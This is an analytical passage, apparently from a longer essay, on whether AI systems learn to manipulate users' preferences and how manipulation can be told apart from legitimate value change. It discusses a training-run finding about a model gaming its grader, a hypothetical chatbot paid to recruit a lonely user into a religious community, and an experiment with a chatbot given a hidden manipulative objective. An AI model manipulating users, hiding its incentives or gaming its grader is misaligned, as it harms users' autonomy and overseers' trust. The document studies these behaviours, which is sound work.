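The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when they averaged over 14 tests, though the growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed little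 during training, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

Unlike the recommender simulations, this evidence comes from a real training run at a leading company. But the grader was a program and the tasks mostly involved code, so the model had nobody to persuade. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is in effect graded by its users, so if it learned the same habit, it could satisfy its grader by changing the user's mind. The o3 results make this more plausible but don't show that it happens.

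### The missing link

No study here traces a single system from an incentive, to the behavior it learned, to a change in real people. The simulations and the work by Williams and colleagues show incentives leading to learned behavior, but their users were simulated. The experiments on X show that a feed can change real people's opinions, but not that the algorithm learned to do so. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most clicks would show conservative posts if they were popular, even if they changed nobody's opinions.

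Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence on users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what people like. A platform could approximate this comparison by training one version of its feed for long-term engagement and another on predictions that hold each user's tastes fixed, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. After a few months, it could show both groups the same varied selection of posts and compare what they chose. If the first feed had learned to recommend different things and its users now chose differently, that would link training for long-term engagement to a change in what people want. Outside researchers can rerank a feed with a browser extension, but only the platforms can retrain the algorithm behind it.

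## Telling manipulation from legitimate change without a fixed baseline

Even if a platform proved that its training had changed what users want, someone would still have to judge whether the change was manipulation. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for this, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply them all to a single case.

Ruth, an accountant, starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings about stress at work, and the conversations turn to what she wants from life. After eight months she resigns, gives up her license and joins a religious community. A year later she says she has never been happier.

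This could have happened in two ways. In the open version, the chatbot answers her questions, tells her what the community's critics say, and suggests that she stay there for a month before resigning. In the recruiting version, the community pays the chatbot's developer for each new member, and the chatbot plays on her loneliness and discourages her from seeing friends who have doubts. Ruth starts and ends with the same preferences in both versions, so comparing her preferences before and after can't show which version happened.

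### Would the earlier self object?

The accountant would probably have been appalled. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a reason to take such objections seriously. He imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does ask her to consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise, because the young man she made it to has in a sense ceased to exist, and only he could release her.

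This depends on Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists of connections of memory, intention and character that vary in strength. When these connections become weak enough, we can describe one life as successive selves. If Ruth once made a friend promise to get her out of any sect she joined, the friend is in the wife's position.

But the same view weakens the earlier self's authority. Parfit notes that someone who promises on behalf of all her later selves may bind only her present one. If the believer is in some sense a different person from the accountant, it isn't obvious why the accountant should decide how the believer lives.

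Parfit makes an exception for clouded judgment. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging later doesn't release you, and you can explain this without treating him as a new self. So what the accountant wanted may matter less than whether the chatbot clouded Ruth's judgment, which depends on how it influenced her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises another difficulty: the earlier self may not know enough to object. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the two definitions that Paul's 2014 book relies on. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Having a child often does both. If joining the community did both for Ruth, the accountant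 was objecting to a life she couldn't fully imagine, by standards she would later give up. Giving earlier selves a veto would also rule out many conversions, careers and marriages that people are glad of.

### Does the later self approve?

Governments sometimes use "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) argues that this test works when people have clear preferences beforehand or need help with self-control, but gives no clear answer when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which people later judge it.

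In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives the extreme example of a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child against his wishes. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government pressured him, even after he learns what methods it used. Ruth might feel the same way about the recruiting chatbot, so her approval can't show that it didn't manipulate her, even if she knows everything it did.

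Pettigrew points out that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, which complicates the approach of some philosophers, who would ask what Ruth wants to want. The accountant wanted to keep caring about her career, and the believer wants to keep her faith. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) likewise notes that a person's higher-order preferences can differ before and after a transformative experience.

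Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes another way approval can mislead. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called preferences like this adaptive, because they adjust to what a person can get, without her noticing the change. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want different things. Ruth may have come to look down on accounting because she can't easily return to it without a license. Someone could check by offering her the job and license back. If she suddenly wants them, her contempt was probably adaptive. If she doesn't, she may have learned something about herself, or she may now depend on the community too much to leave.

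People may also approve of whatever happens to them. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people might be happy with either choice in a life-changing decision. If Ruth would also have been glad to stay an accountant, her gladness isn't evidence that the chatbot steered her well.

### Weighing past and future selves

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a nudge isn't enough to ensure that it's legitimate, as Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120, but adopting a child would lower these values to 12 and 8. She would prefer parenthood at both times, so she would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it. Yet the nudge would lead to a life she values at 12 instead of one she values at 120.

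Pettigrew proposes that people should decide by averaging the values of their past, present and future selves, with weights that they partly choose. If the woman gives her present self a weight of 3/4 and her future self 1/4, parenthood scores

3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99

against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is illegitimate. On Pettigrew's test, these averages have to favor a nudge both before and after it happens.

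Averaging can also favor an option the person doesn't want now. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, and adopting would change these values to 4 and 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the government may nudge her to adopt. Parenthood scores higher whenever her future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight. If Ruth's numbers were similar, the recruiting chatbot would pass by making her happy enough. A system that maximizes moment-by-moment approval exploits the same weakness when it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

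Pettigrew has a partial defense. A person may give less weight to a future self she doesn't recognize, and no weight to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. But an outsider would then need to know Ruth's weights, and Pettigrew accepts that many people have never set any.

### Would it have happened anyway?

This is the counterfactual test that the EU's AI Act applies to decisions. Nobody can observe the answer for one person, but a company could estimate an average by randomly giving a million people the chatbot and another million a version that avoids religion. Suppose 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second join a religious community. If the chatbot discouraged nobody from joining, 100 of the 300 would not have joined with the other version, but the company couldn't tell whether Ruth was one of them.

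Even if we knew the answer, the test would only measure how much difference an influence made, which helps estimate harm but doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate. A good book can change someone's life in a way that nothing else would have, without being manipulative. And if a human recruiter was ready to pressure Ruth in the same way, she would have joined without the chatbot, but this doesn't excuse what the chatbot did.

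### Could she inspect it and resist?

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. A chatbot that kept steering Ruth away from religion to preserve her existing values could also wrong her.

Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any time.

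Ruth could have stopped in the open version, particularly during her month's trial. In the recruiting version, the chatbot took away some of her means of resisting by discouraging her from seeing her friends. This is the first test that separates the two versions, and it doesn't require deciding whether the accountant or the believer has the right values.

It gives less clear answers in ordinary cases. Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, picks up the taste from recommended videos. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the platform may be designed to make stopping difficult. Ammann considers this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Being able to stop can't be necessary for a change to be legitimate, since people sometimes have good reason to give up that ability, for example by checking into a clinic that won't let them leave for a week.

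### Did she want to change in this way?

The clinic's patient agreed in advance to a process she couldn't stop. Franklin and colleagues call a wish like hers a preference-change preference, a preference about how one's preferences form. They distinguish it from a meta-preference, which is about what one's preferences should be. Ruth might be happy to become religious (a meta-preference) but not want software to make her religious for a fee (a preference-change preference).

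The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and character planning are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

A developer could ask about these wishes before the first conversation, when neither Ruth nor the developer knows where it will lead. She might say that she welcomes arguments but doesn't want the chatbot to use her moods against her. That would give her a complaint against the recruiting chatbot however she feels about her new life. She could also consent to influence that bypasses reasoning, such as hypnosis to help her stop smoking, even though a strict test of whether she can inspect and resist it might forbid it.

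However, because few people have thought about this, many would construct their answers on the spot. The chatbot might also change these wishes over eight months. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which seems true here too. If Ruth once ticked a box against emotional appeals, that alone is a poor reason to undo a life she now loves.

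### Autonomy as a social condition

All the tests so far concern Ruth alone. Philosophers who hold a relational view of autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argue that people develop and keep the ability to govern themselves through relationships with others. On this view, Ruth's autonomy depends partly on whether she had people who would take her doubts seriously and argue with her, so a chatbot could weaken it by replacing those people, even if everything it told her was true.

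Marina Oshana defends a stronger version, in which autonomy requires actual control over one's life. A contented slave therefore isn't autonomous, however much he approves of his condition. On this view, Ruth's autonomy depends on whether she could leave the community without losing her home, her income and everyone she knows. An outsider can check this more easily than her state of mind.

The stronger version may count too many changes as manipulation. Some religious orders require obedience, and people join them after years of careful thought. If Ruth did the same, she would have less control over her life afterwards, but it would be odd to conclude that someone had manipulated her. Social conditions seem more useful as evidence about whether she could question the change than as a definition of manipulation.

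### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to turn several of these ideas into limits that an AI system must obey. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a person's preferences θ have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. The state at step t also includes the world xₜ and the person's beliefs bₜ. The AI takes an action aₜ within an interface design mₜ, and the next state follows with some probability:

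(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

This model can represent the difference between telling Ruth something about the community and changing what she cares about. The model by Carroll and colleagues cannot, because its θ includes beliefs. This model also separates what the AI learned to do from what the company designed, such as a notification every evening. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

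The inner coherence constraint limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ × D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

Here D_coh measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do in situation sₜ (the world and the person's beliefs). The sum runs over all steps, and a γ below 1 makes later disagreement count for less. The total must not exceed ε_coh.

The reflective endorsement constraint limits regret:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

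τ is everything that happened, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D_refl is large if, looking back, she would rather have had some readily available alternative.

Neither constraint would reliably rule out the recruiting chatbot. Suppose γ is 1 and, in the open version, Ruth spends six months torn between her career and her growing faith, with a disagreement of 0.5 each month, for a total of 3. In the recruiting version, the chatbot changes all four layers within a month, so the disagreement is 0.5 once and then zero. A limit of 1 on the total would forbid the open version and allow the recruiting one. The endorsement constraint doesn't help, because Ruth is glad at the end of both versions.

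The bounded influence constraint is meant for such cases. It limits how far Ruth's expected preferences may move, in total and at each step, from where they would be under a baseline policy. This would catch the sudden conversion, but it again requires a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that developers choose one to suit the setting, such as minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. Ruth changed a great deal compared with someone who had no chatbot, but perhaps not compared with someone who spent eight months talking to a priest.

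The formula also compares averages, so it can miss large effects that go in opposite directions. If a chatbot were equally likely to make Ruth devout or fiercely antireligious, the two shifts could cancel out, and the chatbot would appear to have no influence on her.

| Constraint | What it requires | What nobody can yet measure well |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between layers of preference | What each layer favors, separately from the others |
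| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end | Whether the influence itself removed the regret |
| Bounded influence | Limited and gradual change compared with a baseline | What this person would want under the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Beliefs that shape preferences don't become less accurate | Errors where reliable evidence is scarce |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Options stay open while the system is unsure what the person wants | Which futures she could still reach, and still come to want |

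Kanwal and Tran acknowledge these gaps and call their proposal a sketch. They don't specify how to divide θ into layers, how to measure distances between preferences, or where to set the limits. Better data could help with the first two, but the limits depend on how much change people think an AI system should be allowed to cause. For now, the constraint on keeping options open may be the most practical for someone like Ruth. A chatbot could roughly follow it by suggesting she take a leave of absence before resigning, without measuring her values.

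### Does disclosure help people resist?

A test based on whether people can inspect and resist an influence would be of little use if they gave in even when they could see it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective, some people got a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these people could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

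Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. People who got the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). But confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, and people who got the disclosures rarely confronted the chatbot. Only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages challenged its motives, while 40.5% offered no resistance. Most of the protection may therefore have come from people privately discounting what they read.

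The result shows that people can resist this kind of influence when someone identifies it correctly, but identifying it is much harder in practice. The interface relied on the chatbot writing down its tactic before each reply, and a company that wanted to hide a chatbot's goals would not supply this plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

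Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the warnings were never wrong. The researchers didn't test the warnings on an honest chatbot, where they might have made people reject good advice just as readily. To show that disclosure helps people tell manipulation from persuasion, an experiment would also need a group that gets accurate advice with the same warnings. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired, because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

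Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do much less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages changed support for the policies by about 9.7 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed their support.

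This isn't necessarily a failure to resist, because readers may have judged the argument on its content, and who wrote it has little bearing on whether it is sound. The label also didn't tell them what the writer wanted or whether the argument left anything out. In the recruiting version, Ruth knows from the start that she is talking to an AI, but she doesn't know about the fee.

### If everything shapes preferences, is manipulation an empty idea?

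Ruth's ambition to be an accountant also had outside causes, perhaps her parents or her school. If all preferences have outside causes, it may seem arbitrary to call some of those causes manipulation. This is a good objection to any account that relies on an original self that nobody has influenced, because no such self exists. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and note that schools and public health campaigns do so deliberately.

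But it doesn't follow that all influences are alike. All beliefs have causes too, and we still distinguish a belief caused by evidence from one caused by a blow to the head. Daniel and Elsa both love jazz because of things that happened to them, but only Elsa was in a cult that prevented her from questioning what was happening.

In the experiments, most of the manipulative chatbot's influence disappeared when people could see its tactics, whereas arguments labelled as AI-written were as persuasive as unlabelled ones. This suggests a difference that researchers can measure, which is how much of an influence would survive if the person knew the methods and motives behind it. It also matters when the person finds out. The adoptive father in Pettigrew's example learned everything and approved, but only after he had come to love the child. Ruth would need to learn about the fee while she could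 still easily keep her job.

This comparison separates manipulation from legitimate change only by degree, and it isn't enough on its own. Some influences, such as addiction, work even on people who fully understand them. Others, such as a friend's tact, stop working when people notice them but seem harmless. Still, the comparison doesn't require anyone to find Ruth's true preferences.

### A group whose norm someone faked

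Suppose a tenants' association has 100 members, of whom 70 support a new housing project. Someone adds dozens of fake members to its online forum, and they all write that real tenants oppose new building. After a year, most of the real members say so too.

The earlier association would have objected to this outcome, but it might equally have objected to losing an honest debate. Its later approval is even weaker evidence than Ruth's, because each member may approve partly because the others seem to. The membership may also have changed. If 40 of the 100 members supported the project but felt unwelcome and left, the 30 opponents would go from 30% of the membership to 50% without anyone changing her mind. To work out what would have happened anyway, researchers have to imagine the forum without the fake posts for all members at once.

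Asking whether each member could inspect and resist the influence is also misleading. A member can read the arguments, check the facts and close the forum, but she can't check how many of the people agreeing with each other are real. If she alone discovers the truth, she still lives among neighbors who believe in the norm, and she may lose friends by speaking up. For a group, the ability to resist has to include a way for members to find out together what they really think, such as a secret ballot.

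A group's wishes about how it changes are easier to identify than Ruth's, because many groups write them down. An association may have rules about who can join, who can vote and how much notice a meeting needs. Fake tenants break these rules whichever side they take, so the association can object without first deciding whether the project is a good idea. The Zurich experiment broke a similar rule on r/ChangeMyView.

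Once the association learns about the fake accounts, it could remove them, tell everyone which posts came from them, and hold a secret ballot that includes the 40 people who left. If a majority still opposes the project, some members may have been persuaded by real neighbors whom the fake posts had misled. Those members would at least be choosing to keep their view knowing how it spread.
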